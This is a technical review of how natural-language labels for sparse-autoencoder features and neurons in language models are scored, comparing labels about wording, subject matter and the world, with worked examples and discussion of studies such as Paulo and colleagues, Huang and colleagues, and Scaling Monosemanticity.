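In the "buffer" case, the higher-scoring label covers words that have little in common except their spelling. In the food case, the subject-matter label scores much higher. So neither detection nor fuzzing always gives the higher score to the label about wording, and in both cases the higher-scoring label better described when the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how the explainer's examples affect its labels, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of label scores higher.

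### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels against a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding scores correlated much less, at 0.34 and 0.32.

The rating scale may have helped fuzzing. Raters chose from four options. The lowest was for a label unrelated to the text, the third was for one that was incomplete but present in the text, and the top one read "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". If a feature fires only on "it", a rater who took this wording literally would give the label "text about the weather" at most the third option, even if the label picked out every passage correctly. The ratings were therefore partly about tokens, so fuzzing, which also tests tokens, could be expected to agree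 with them better.

The lead is also small for a sample of 81 labels. The top three correlations each have a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07, so their order could change with another sample. Asking raters separately about the passage and the tokens would show whether people prefer labels that fuzzing scores highly.

### Thirty-two tokens of context

The explainer and the scorer both work from passages of 32 tokens, roughly 25 English words. Paulo and colleagues think this is enough for most features, but they expect their pipeline to miss features that are active over longer stretches of text. They left these "long-range" features for future work because longer passages would require giving the explainer fewer examples or paying for a more powerful one.

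Paulo and colleagues recorded each feature's activations while the model read 256 tokens at a time, but the scorer sees only 32-token excerpts, so an activation can depend on text that the scorer never sees. For example, a novel might make clear on one page that its narrator is remembering a storm, and describe the storm on the next. A 32-token excerpt from the description could look just like a diary entry. If a feature fired on rain in fiction but not in diaries, the scorer would struggle to apply even a correct label. It could apply the label "the word rain" without this difficulty, because it can check for the word in the excerpt alone.

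Small changes to excerpt length made no significant difference to the scores that Paulo and colleagues measured. This is weak evidence about long-range features, since a few of them could score poorly without changing the typical score. Some features may also go unscored because they never fire. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer never fired in the 10 million tokens of text. The share fell to 5% with contexts of 1,024 tokens, which suggests that some features need more preceding text than the pipeline normally supplies.

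### Easy negatives

Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so the negatives, random passages where a feature doesn't fire, are usually about something unrelated to what activates it. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a certain context, because the token rarely appears in them.

Broad labels therefore lose little score, as they do with top-and-random excerpts in simulation. For the "stop" feature, if one random passage in 100 contains the word, the label "the word stop" is right about every activating passage and wrong about roughly 1% of the negatives, so it scores 0.995 on average. If every negative contained "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, the same label would score 0.5.

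A label can also have high balanced accuracy but very low precision in ordinary text. A label that fits every activating passage and 2% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.99. If the feature fires on one passage in 1,000, the label fits about 20 non-activating passages for every activating one, so its precision is less than 5%.

Random negatives are just as unhelpful for choosing between "the word rain" and "text about rain". Neither label fits a passage about football or tax, so both score almost perfectly on the negatives, and the comparison depends on which label covers more of the activating passages. A passage like "Can I take a rain check on lunch?" would separate them if the feature did not activate on it, but a sample of 20 or even 100 random passages will rarely include one. Random negatives therefore favour broad labels of both kinds, and could help a subject-matter label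 beat a more accurate wording label, or the other way round.

EleutherAI tried harder negatives, using passages that activate similar features, meaning those whose SAE directions point almost the same way. It kept the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for similar features that fire together. Paulo and colleagues still described this approach as possible, and cited earlier findings that a significant fraction of labels can't be used to tell similar features apart. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still used random negatives for detection in 2026, with ten per feature.

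EleutherAI also suggested replacing a token that activates the feature with a synonym that doesn't. This would test more directly whether the feature responds to wording or subject matter. If the feature fires on "rain all morning" but not on "drizzle all morning", the second passage counts against the label "text about rain" and supports "the word rain". If it fires on both, the label "the word rain" wrongly excludes the second passage.

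Another way to expose a broad label is to have a language model write passages from it and check whether they activate the feature. When EleutherAI did this with ten passages per label, the text written from a significant fraction of labels failed to activate their features. Either the model wrote poor examples or the labels left out essential context. The test can also miss a broad label, because a model given the label "the word stop" might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop".

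### Scoring well without a label

Scorers use the labels to some extent. Paulo and colleagues found median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection with the real labels, but 0.51 on both tests with random ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found a similar drop in detection scores for Jev, from 0.803 with the right labels to 0.504 with labels shuffled among the features.

However, a scorer may do well in fuzzing without the label. The preprint examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Features usually fire most strongly on the middle (ninth) token of Neuronpedia's snippets, so the correct marks nearly always include that token, while the wrong marks, which are in other passages, almost never do. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models used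 as scorers averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the preprint reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the wrong marks went to random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear (p = 0.16). A rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969, and this result doesn't depend on their positions. Wrongly marked passages had 3.6 marks on average, and correctly marked ones had 1.9.

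Changing the window doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 27 newer runs on Gemma features, which used 127-token windows where the strongest firing could be anywhere, the centre-token rule fell to 0.552. The count rule reached 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the scorers. In test passages built for the preprint with the current delphi code, every wrongly marked passage had a mark at the same position, compared with only 4.3% of correctly marked passages. Answering yes whenever that position had no mark scored 0.978.

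The preprint derives a limit for all rules of this kind:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance between the marks on correctly and wrongly marked passages, is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any property of the marks. If 97% of correctly marked passages have a mark at the centre and only 1% of the others do, a rule based on the centre reaches ½ × (1 + 0.96) = 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and no rule based only on marks can beat 0.5. The preprint therefore proposes copying the pattern of marks from a random activating passage onto each negative, though no such passages were built or tested for it. This would remove the clue in the marks but would not make the negatives harder to reject from their text.

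The language models showed little sign of relying on the centre token. For the first 50 features, the centre-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 of the passages shown to each of three scorers. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages without a centre mark and rejected all five negatives that had one. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher on features for which the count rule also worked well (Spearman correlation of about 0.3).

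The preprint also didn't show that such clues change how features rank. Its main test used Jev's simulation scores for 49 features, not fuzzing scores. The ranking from Neuronpedia's centred passages was similar to the ranking from ordinary text, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. But when checked on artificial rankings, the test flagged a problem in every run only if the firing position had a weight of at least 0.7, so it could have missed a moderate distortion.

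A scorer that followed the marks would give two labels of the same feature about the same score. This would hide a difference between a label about wording and one about subject matter, without favouring either. The preprint mentions another flaw in delphi that might favour labels about wording. Ten of the 50 activating test passages for each feature were also among the examples the explainer had seen. A label that listed words from those examples would have an advantage on them, although the preprint did not measure the effect.

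### Rewording a label

A fair comparison of labels should depend on what they mean, not how they are phrased. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this by generating three paraphrases of each label and scoring every version on the same passages, using features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so a value of 1 would mean that rewording changed nothing.

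| Test | Reliability under rewording, Pythia-160M | Reliability under rewording, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.240 | 0.267 |
| Detection | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| Simulation | 0.860 | 0.930 |

The paper concludes that fuzzing responds to surface wording more than to meaning. But reliability also depends on how much scores differ between features, and the fuzzing scores were all close together, averaging about 0.56. Based on the spreads that the paper reports for Pythia-160M, rewording typically moved a score by about 0.08 for fuzzing, 0.12 for simulation and 0.05 for detection. Fuzzing was therefore steadier than simulation in absolute terms, and its lower reliability comes from how little its scores differed between features. The comparison with detection counts more against fuzzing, because detection scores had a similar spread but moved much less.

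Other details make the result hard to apply to fuzzing in general. The average score of 0.56 is close to guessing and far below the median of 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues found. The paper says its fuzzing test works within activating passages, which is the version that EleutherAI's scorer had failed at. Its printed simulation prompt asks for one number per passage instead of one per token, so its "simulation" scores may be closer to detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which could make all three tests look more stable than they are.

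The random choice of passages matters even more for some tests. For one Pythia feature, five draws of passages led to almost identical labels. All five scored 0.650 on detection, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. By comparison, the design of the SAE accounted for at most 15% of the variance in any of the scores, and almost none for fuzzing.

Phrasing alone can obscure whether a label about wording scores higher than one about subject matter. If rewording a label typically changes its fuzzing score by 0.08, rewording both labels typically changes the difference between their scores by about 0.12. A lead of 0.1 for "the word rain" over "text about rain" could then disappear if either label were phrased differently, so researchers would need to score several paraphrases of both before concluding that one kind of label scores higher.

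## How labels about the world lose points when activations are predicted from text

Some differences in score would remain even if every label were phrased as well as possible and scorers never made mistakes. A model computes its activations from tokens, so a full description of the tokens can predict them perfectly. Knowing the weather isn't enough to predict the activations, because people write all sorts of things while it rains. A label such as "rain is falling" therefore loses points if a simulator treats it as a claim about the weather. Real simulators see only text, so the label may avoid this loss, but only if the simulator treats it as a description of the text.

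### The highest score that a fact about the world allows

The model's weights are fixed, so the activation a at any token is a function of that token and the ones before it. Someone who knew the function and had the text could predict every activation exactly, which would give a simulation score of 1.

Now suppose that someone has to predict a from W, a fact about the world such as whether rain is falling where the author is sitting. (W has to leave out the text itself, since a complete description of the world would include the file.) The best prediction is E[a | W], the average activation over all tokens for which W has the same value. Its correlation with the true activations is

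r_max = √[ Var(E[a | W]) / Var(a) ]

and no other prediction from W can do better. To see why, let g be any such prediction. It takes a single value wherever W does, so its covariance with a depends only on the averages: Cov(a, g) = Cov(E[a | W], g). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

Cov(a, g) ≤ SD(E[a | W]) · SD(g)

Dividing both sides by SD(a) · SD(g) turns the left side into the correlation and the right side into r_max. r_max is the same correlation ratio that limits labels describing whole passages, except that the tokens are now grouped by the state of the world.

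The ratio is 1 only if the activation never varies while W stays the same. For a feature that responds to talk of rain, the ratio will be well below 1, because during the same downpour one person writes "rain all morning" and another writes a tax guide.

The argument is incomplete, because the prediction that scores 1 uses everything about the tokens, and no explainer writes a label like that. A short wording label has its own correlation ratio, which could be lower than a world label's. So some description of the tokens always does at least as well as the world label, but it may be far too long to use as a label.

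### Correlation as a theory of content

Roche and Sober examine a theory on which a state's content is whichever candidate has the highest Pearson correlation with the state, the same rule that simulation scoring uses. They prove that the nearest cause in a causal chain always has the highest correlation, as long as each cause makes the later links more likely and each link screens off the earlier ones.

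There is a short way to see the result. Write D, P and S again for the distal cause, the proximal cause and the state, and suppose that each of them either occurs or doesn't. Because P screens off D, D is correlated with S only to the extent that D is correlated with P:

r(D, S) = r(D, P) · r(P, S)

Unless D and P always occur together, r(D, P) is less than 1, so the distal cause has the lower correlation. The world label's score is the wording label's score multiplied by the correlation between the wording and the world.

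Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, works in a similar way. If BA(D) and BA(P) are the scores for labels that name D and P, then

BA(D) − ½ = [BA(P) − ½] · [Pr(D | P) − Pr(D | not-P)]

The last bracket is also less than 1 unless D and P always go together, so replacing correlations with yes-or-no judgments doesn't remove the disadvantage.

Roche and Sober go through eight basic probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none can solve both the distality problem and the disjunction problem. Choosing the candidate content that shares the most information with the state doesn't help either, because a signal can't gain information about its source as it passes along a chain.

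One of the basic theories, which chooses the candidate that is most probable given the state, can pick the remote cause. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the intended content has a probability of 0.68 given the state, compared with 0.63 for the nearer cause. For labels, this probability is recall, the share of firings that a label covers. But choosing labels by recall would favour broad ones, since "some text" covers every firing, and the theory fails the disjunction problem for the same reason. Roche and Sober also found a formula that passes both tests. It subtracts the square of a candidate's prior probability from the square of its probability given the state. They call it "rather strange-looking" and show that it fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem.

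They quote an example from Artiga and Sebastián that shows how far the preference for near causes can go. One area of the brain responds to faces, but its activity probably depends even more closely on neurons at an earlier stage of vision. A theory on which a brain area represents whatever its activity depends on most would imply that this area represents those neurons. In a language model, likewise, the activations in an earlier layer determine a feature's activation as completely as the tokens do, so they predict it equally well. The only reason pipelines never return "the activations of layer 5" as a label is that they instruct explainers to describe text. That instruction keeps labels from describing the model's internals, but nothing comparable leads them to describe the world beyond the text.

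The theorem applies to a wording label only if the wording it names screens off the world from the activation. The label "the word rain" often fails this condition. For example, if a feature also responds to "drizzle", it fires more often when rain is falling, even among tokens other than "rain". Only a complete description of the tokens is guaranteed to screen off the weather.

### Three labels on 100 tokens

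In a hypothetical sample of 100 tokens, ten are the word "rain". Seven of these appear in true reports of rain, and the other three appear in a denial, a failed forecast and an invented scene, where no rain fell. Three more tokens, such as "drizzle", report real rain in other words. Feature A fires on the word "rain", while feature B fires on all 13 of these tokens. Both features always fire with the same strength.

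| Tokens | Number | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" in a true report | 7 | fires | fires |
| "Rain" where no rain fell | 3 | fires | fires |
| Another word that reports real rain | 3 | silent | fires |
| Everything else | 87 | silent | silent |

Given the label "the word rain", the simulator predicts firing at ten tokens, and given "text about rain", at 13. The world label is "rain is falling", and we assume for now that the simulator has all the facts about the weather. With this label, it predicts firing at every token that reports rain that really fell. There are also ten of these tokens, but only seven are the word "rain".

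When firings and predictions are both yes-or-no, the correlation simplifies to

r = (n·k − L·F) / √[ L(n − L) · F(n − F) ]

where n is the number of tokens, L is the number at which the label predicts a firing, F is the number at which the feature fires, and k is the number where both happen. Roche and Sober use the same formula, written with probabilities instead of counts.

For feature A and the world label, n = 100, L = 10, F = 10 and k = 7, so the score is (700 − 100)/√(10 × 90 × 10 × 90) = 600/900, or 0.67. For feature A and "text about rain", L = 13 and k = 10, which gives (1,000 − 130)/√(13 × 87 × 10 × 90) = 870/1,009, or 0.86. The other scores follow in the same way:

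| Label | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| "The word rain" | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| "Text about rain" | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| "Rain is falling", read strictly | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The world label never comes first. It comes last for feature A and ties with the wording label for feature B.

For feature A, 0.67 is also the highest score that predictions based only on this fact about the world can reach. The feature's average activation is 0.7 over the ten tokens that report real rain and 3/90 over the rest. The variance of these averages across all the tokens is 0.04 and the variance of the activations is 0.09, so the ceiling is √(0.04/0.09), or 0.67. The correlation between the word and real reports of rain is also 0.67, consistent with the product rule.

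The product rule doesn't hold for feature B, because the feature fires on the three tokens that report rain in other words. The world label wrongly predicts no activation where no rain fell, and the wording label wrongly predicts no activation at "drizzle". The two labels tie only because the example has three tokens of each kind.

This reading of the world label is generous, since it applies the label only to tokens that report rain. A fully literal simulator would predict that the feature fires on every token written while it was raining, including those in the tax guide. If 30 of the remaining 87 tokens were written while it was raining, the literal label would score 0.20 for feature A and 0.29 for feature B.

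### Misrepresentation counts against the label

Suppose feature B represents falling rain. A realist, who thinks a feature has its content whether or not a label with that content predicts well, could accept this and still expect the feature to make mistakes. It fires at the denial, the failed forecast and the invented scene, where no rain fell, so it misrepresents the weather three times. The label "rain is falling" is then correct about the feature's content but scores 0.86 because it predicts no activation at those three tokens, while "text about rain", which the realist thinks is wrong, scores 1.00.

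A strict world label loses points for every case that the realist would call misrepresentation. If a feature fires rarely, never misses a real case and is wrong in a fraction e of its firings, the correct label scores about √(1 − e). That score is 0.71 when half the firings are wrong and 0.32 when nine in ten are. A pipeline that drops low-scoring labels would therefore discard correct labels for the most error-prone features, which are probably the ones that someone monitoring a model most needs to understand.

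The highest-scoring label doesn't always include every case where the feature fires by mistake. Roche and Sober note that the highest-correlation theory can solve the disjunction problem, meaning it sometimes assigns the content "dog" rather than "dog or distant fox". In the rain example, if feature B fired at only one of the three tokens where no rain fell, "rain is falling" would score 0.95 and "text about rain" 0.91. If it fired at two of them, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.96. For features that fire rarely, a broader label starts to score higher when the feature fires in roughly half of the cases that the broader label adds.

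If a novel and a diary contain the same passage and the same preceding text, a model trained on text computes the same activations for both. A feature that fires on the diary's true report must therefore also fire on the novel's invented one. The feature can avoid firing on a false report only where the text gives some sign that the report is false, such as the word "no" in a denial.

The realist could answer that a label should include the feature's mistakes, for example "rain is falling, but denials, forecasts and fiction also set it off". This longer label would score 1.00 for feature B, but so would "text about rain", because both predict the same firings. The score therefore can't show whether the three extra firings are mistakes or part of what the feature represents.

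### World labels as sets of strings

So far the simulator has had information about where it was raining. A real simulator receives only a label and some text, which is sometimes enough to apply a label about the world. A simulator that has learned geography can apply "true statements about capital cities" fairly strictly by checking the statements against what it has learned. But it can't check whether rain fell on an unnamed street on the day someone wrote a diary entry, so it has to treat "rain is falling" as a description of the text.

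This reading usually raises the label's score. The simulator might apply the label to any text that presents rain as falling, including the invented scene but not the denial or the forecast. It might also apply the label to all text about rain.

| How the simulator reads "rain is falling" | Predicted firings | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of rain that really fell | 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
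| Text that presents rain as falling | 11 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Text about rain | 13 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

On the broadest reading, the world label "rain is falling" scores the same as "text about rain" for both features, with a perfect 1.00 for feature B. But the simulator has reinterpreted the label, so someone who later sees "rain is falling" beside that score could easily mistake the score for evidence about the weather.

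In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues openly adopt the textual reading. They grant that the label "years between 2000 and 2003" intuitively refers to certain years, which are abstract entities, not text. But this is hard to test on language models, "which deal only with strings", so they take the label to mean a set of strings that includes "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". The set is infinite because a year can be described in endless ways, so an experiment uses a finite sample.

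On this definition, a label is correct if the neuron fires on all the strings in the set and on no others, whether or not the surrounding sentence is true. In the test sentence "Castro took power in Cuba in 1959", the neuron fires on "1959", as its label about four-digit years predicts. The wrong year would have supported the label equally well. So a neuron can't misrepresent a date, and any mismatch between the neuron and the label counts as a mistake in the label.

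A label can be vague even when it is treated as describing a set of strings. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. When an explainer names a thing and adds "related", the text that the label covers depends on how the simulator interprets it.

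### An audit of high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 randomly chosen labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels in total, somewhat more than OpenAI had announced.

They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fitted the label. GPT-3.5 had trouble with labels about spelling because it has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so they used a program to apply those labels. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

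Precision was 0.64, which means that the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels. Recall was 0.50, so the labels covered only half of the words on which the neurons fired. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each label, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels therefore say something about their neurons, but much less than a score of 0.8 suggests. (The same paper also tests whether neurons with a given label affect the model's output in the way that the label implies.)

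The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against simulation scoring than it looks, because all 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1. Over such a narrow range, the correlation could be close to zero even if the two measures agreed fairly well across all neurons. The audit also counts any activation above zero as a firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one but has little effect on a simulation score.

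Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between high scores and low precision to top-and-random sampling. For example, the label "year 2000 and 2001" is half wrong for a neuron that fires only on "2000". But if one random excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts in a test will contain it. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' own test would detect the mistake, because about half of the words it draws from the label would be "2001".

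The small number of excerpts could also keep a strict world label from losing points. If three of every 13 passages that activate feature B are false reports, a set of five such passages has about a 27% chance of containing none. The label "rain is falling" would then lose no points for activations on false reports, even if the simulator had access to the actual weather.

The audit includes one comparison between labels about form, such as spelling, and all other labels. The form labels had a precision of 0.78, and the rest had 0.62. A bias toward wording would produce a difference in this direction. But the two groups describe different neurons, and a neuron that responds to spelling may be easier to describe accurately. The averages also suggest that only about one label in eight was about form, so the higher figure probably rests on about 40 labels.

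For some mismatches, it can be reasonable to fault the label instead of the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it failed to fire on days that didn't follow "on". Since the presence or absence of "on" explains both kinds of mismatch, the label is more likely to be at fault than the neuron, although a realist could say that the neuron represents days and makes mistakes in both directions.

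Another neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues replaced words such as "negligible" with opposites such as "drastic", and the neuron responded about as strongly to the opposites. If it represented smallness, it would be wrong nearly as often as it was right. More plausibly, it responds to words for the size of a change. They found at least six cases with opposites among 100 labels that they inspected by hand. In most of the others, the neuron fired on a coherent group of things unrelated to the label.

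### Features that follow a single word or its spelling

If a feature responds only to a word or its spelling, a label about wording should score higher than labels about subject matter or the world. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues studied features that have little else to respond to because they come from models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions were closest at the larger sizes.

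A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which is normally the same every time the token appears. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues instead gave the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that two occurrences of "rain" had nothing in common. Fuzzing scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that they depend on consistent embeddings. The random models still had consistent embeddings, which may be why their features scored well.

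Heap and colleagues also wanted a measure of how abstract a feature is. They used the entropy of its activation across different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ · log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the excerpts that activate it most. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 for a feature that fires only on "rain" and 2 for a feature whose activation is split equally among "rain", "drizzle", "storm" and "umbrella".

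In the trained models, average entropy rose from early layers to late ones. It was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way, so their features stayed close to single tokens across layers. The fuzzing scores barely reflected this difference.

In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. The pattern was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and high scores. This suggests that fuzzing doesn't always penalise features for responding to many different words. The score seems to depend on whether the words have something in common that a label can state.

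Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. The control features had the highest entropy because they fired on unrelated tokens. A feature for text in capital letters would also have high entropy, although it responds only to wording. Low entropy is more informative, since a feature that fires on one token has at most a narrow range of contents.

The explainer gave some of these features labels about subject matter they almost certainly don't represent, since the models never learned anything about it. One feature, from an untrained model, fired on the token "trainers". Its strongest excerpts were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes, and its label begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another feature, from a model with random weights, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".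 Its label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Similar labels turn up in a fully trained model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using the labels on Neuronpedia. A feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Another, whose label is about the word "Morocco" and related concepts, also fires on "morsel" and "morals". A feature supposedly for hazards and influential experiences fires on the "exposure" of a photograph.

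Context can also mislead an explainer. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires on what follows wording such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison, but doesn't fire on "coffee" by itself. A label about sentence patterns would fit it better.

Ronge and colleagues also describe a different kind of feature, for "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on "espresso", "cappuccino", and words for coffee in German and Japanese. No single spelling could explain this pattern, which supports a label about subject matter but gives no reason to think that the feature represents actual coffee.

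Fine distinctions between labels were less reliable. Five features in the same layer had different labels about coffee, such as one for coffee culture and another for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and compared how strongly all five features responded. By their normalised totals, the intended feature responded most strongly to its own terms for only two of the five labels. They chose their examples to warn against hasty generalisation and don't claim they are representative, so the examples don't show how many features respond to spelling.

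These labels suggest that explainers can describe subject matter when the feature responds to a string, which is the opposite of a bias toward wording. Scoring may not correct the mistake. Suppose that 95% of the passages on which the "coff" feature fires are about coffee, and that the label "references to coffee" wrongly includes almost none of the random passages in a detection test. That label would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.975, compared with 1.00 for "the letters coff". Rewording a label typically changes its detection score by about twice that difference.

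## When labels about the world predict better than labels about wording

The label "references to coffee" is wrong for a feature that responds to the letters "coff", but if a feature responds to coffee in whatever words people use for it, that label can predict its activations better than any equally short list of words. A complete description of the tokens would predict the activations perfectly, but it might run to thousands of entries, and explainers write only a phrase or a sentence.

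### One landmark in many words

Suppose a feature fires once on every reference to the Eiffel Tower, always with the same strength. A large sample of text contains 100 such references. Forty use the words "Eiffel Tower". Another 30 use its name in other languages: 12 use "Tour Eiffel", eight use "Torre Eiffel", four use "Eiffelturm", and six use other names. Ten use the nickname "the Iron Lady". The last 20 are descriptions, such as "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars", that each occur only once. The sample also contains 20 passages in which "the Iron Lady" means Margaret Thatcher, and the feature doesn't fire on those.

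When firings and predictions are both rare, the yes-or-no correlation simplifies to

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

For example, the first label below predicts 40 of the 100 firings and makes no false predictions, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its score is √0.4, or 0.63.

| Label | Predicted firings | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The words Eiffel Tower" | 40 | 40 | 0.63 |
| "The words Eiffel Tower, Tour Eiffel, Torre Eiffel or Eiffelturm" | 64 | 64 | 0.80 |
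| The same four names and "Iron Lady" | 94 | 74 | 0.76 |
| The tower's name in every language in the sample | 70 | 70 | 0.84 |
| "References to the Eiffel Tower" | 95 | 90 | 0.92 |

The last row is for a simulator assumed to miss ten references and wrongly predict firing on five references to other towers. Adding the nickname "Iron Lady" to the list of names lowers the list's score, because the nickname means Thatcher two thirds of the time.

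A list of the names in every language and all 20 descriptions would still score higher on this sample, at 0.95. But a new sample would contain different descriptions, so those 20 entries would predict nothing and the score would fall back to about 0.84. Even on the original sample, each one-off description adds less than 0.01, far less than the effect of rewording a label.

The subject-matter label's lead depends on what the simulator knows. If the simulator recognised the tower only by its English name, "references to the Eiffel Tower" would score 0.63, the same as the first label. For the subject-matter label to beat the list of names in every language, a simulator that made no false predictions would have to recognise more than 70 of the 100 references.

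When a feature responds to a single string, the wording label is both short and accurate. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for labelling features from their directions instead of from example passages, includes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The token that activates it most is consistently "forever", and the new method gives it that label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature for the word "Hates" in film titles. Its baseline label was about third-person singular verbs, and text written from that label failed to activate the feature. Both cases were selected to show what the methods can do, so we can't infer from them how common such mistakes are.

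Features that seem to represent abstract behaviour can also turn out to respond to a single word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that written-out reasoning often contains cue words, such as "wait", that are missing from other text. A feature that fires on "wait" can therefore separate reasoning from other text without representing reasoning. The paper doesn't rule out features that respond to both the cue and the reasoning.

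### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts both text and images. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. One of them, the best-known feature for a landmark, fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

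"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested the label of its Golden Gate Bridge feature by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label matched the text at about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The text at the strongest activations matched very well. This measure, which the paper calls specificity, resembles precision. It can't distinguish the label "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" from "the words Golden Gate Bridge" when the text contains the name, as it does in all five of the strongly activating examples that the paper prints.

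Recall, which they call sensitivity, would separate the two labels, but they didn't score it, explaining that it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, and so would not activate on much of the text that fits the label.

As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, with any English in parentheses removed. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation on every sentence. The Greek sentence spells out the sound of the English name, while the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it, so a shared spelling can't explain the result. But each sentence names the bridge as well as describing it, so the check doesn't show that a description alone would activate the feature.

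The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. A list of strings can't predict this response, so the response is good evidence against a wording label. The specificity ratings left it out because they used passages from the SAE's training text. A label's score on a text-only test can't reflect how well the label predicts the response to pictures.

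Templeton and colleagues chose the features for this analysis because they were easy to interpret. For a broader comparison, they took 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons, and had Claude 3 Opus write labels and use them to predict activations on new text, as in simulation scoring. The SAE features scored higher on average. This comparison of features with neurons doesn't show whether a label about the world or a label about wording scores higher for the same feature.

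The same SAE also has features for wording. For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the second most active feature fires on the word "bridge" in several languages, and the third fires on words in phrases involving "Golden Gate". The fifth fires on names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. One token can therefore activate features that need different kinds of label.

### Features that span languages and images

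A feature that responds across languages can still be about text. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports SAE features for grammatical concepts shared by languages with very different structures. A short label for such a feature can cover endless strings, but it is still proximal because grammar is a property of text.

Features for a single language also show that a limit on label length rules out long lists, but not every label about wording. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds features that are often active in one language and uses them to identify the language of a text. One such feature could be labelled "text in French", which is short but covers far more strings than "references to the Eiffel Tower".

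O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate a text's subject matter from its language. They wrote English texts from the classes in an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations, and translated the texts into French and Chinese. They then averaged the SAE activations from the three versions in Gemma 2B. The averages matched the ontology's relations better than the activations from one language did, which suggests that text in a single language activates both features for its subject and features for its language.

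The evidence on images is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of SAE features for images and text about the same class of object, using LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts both. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, although the paper calls this result preliminary. Some of the overlap could come from features that respond to almost anything. Templeton and colleagues had to filter out features that fired strongly on many unrelated images.

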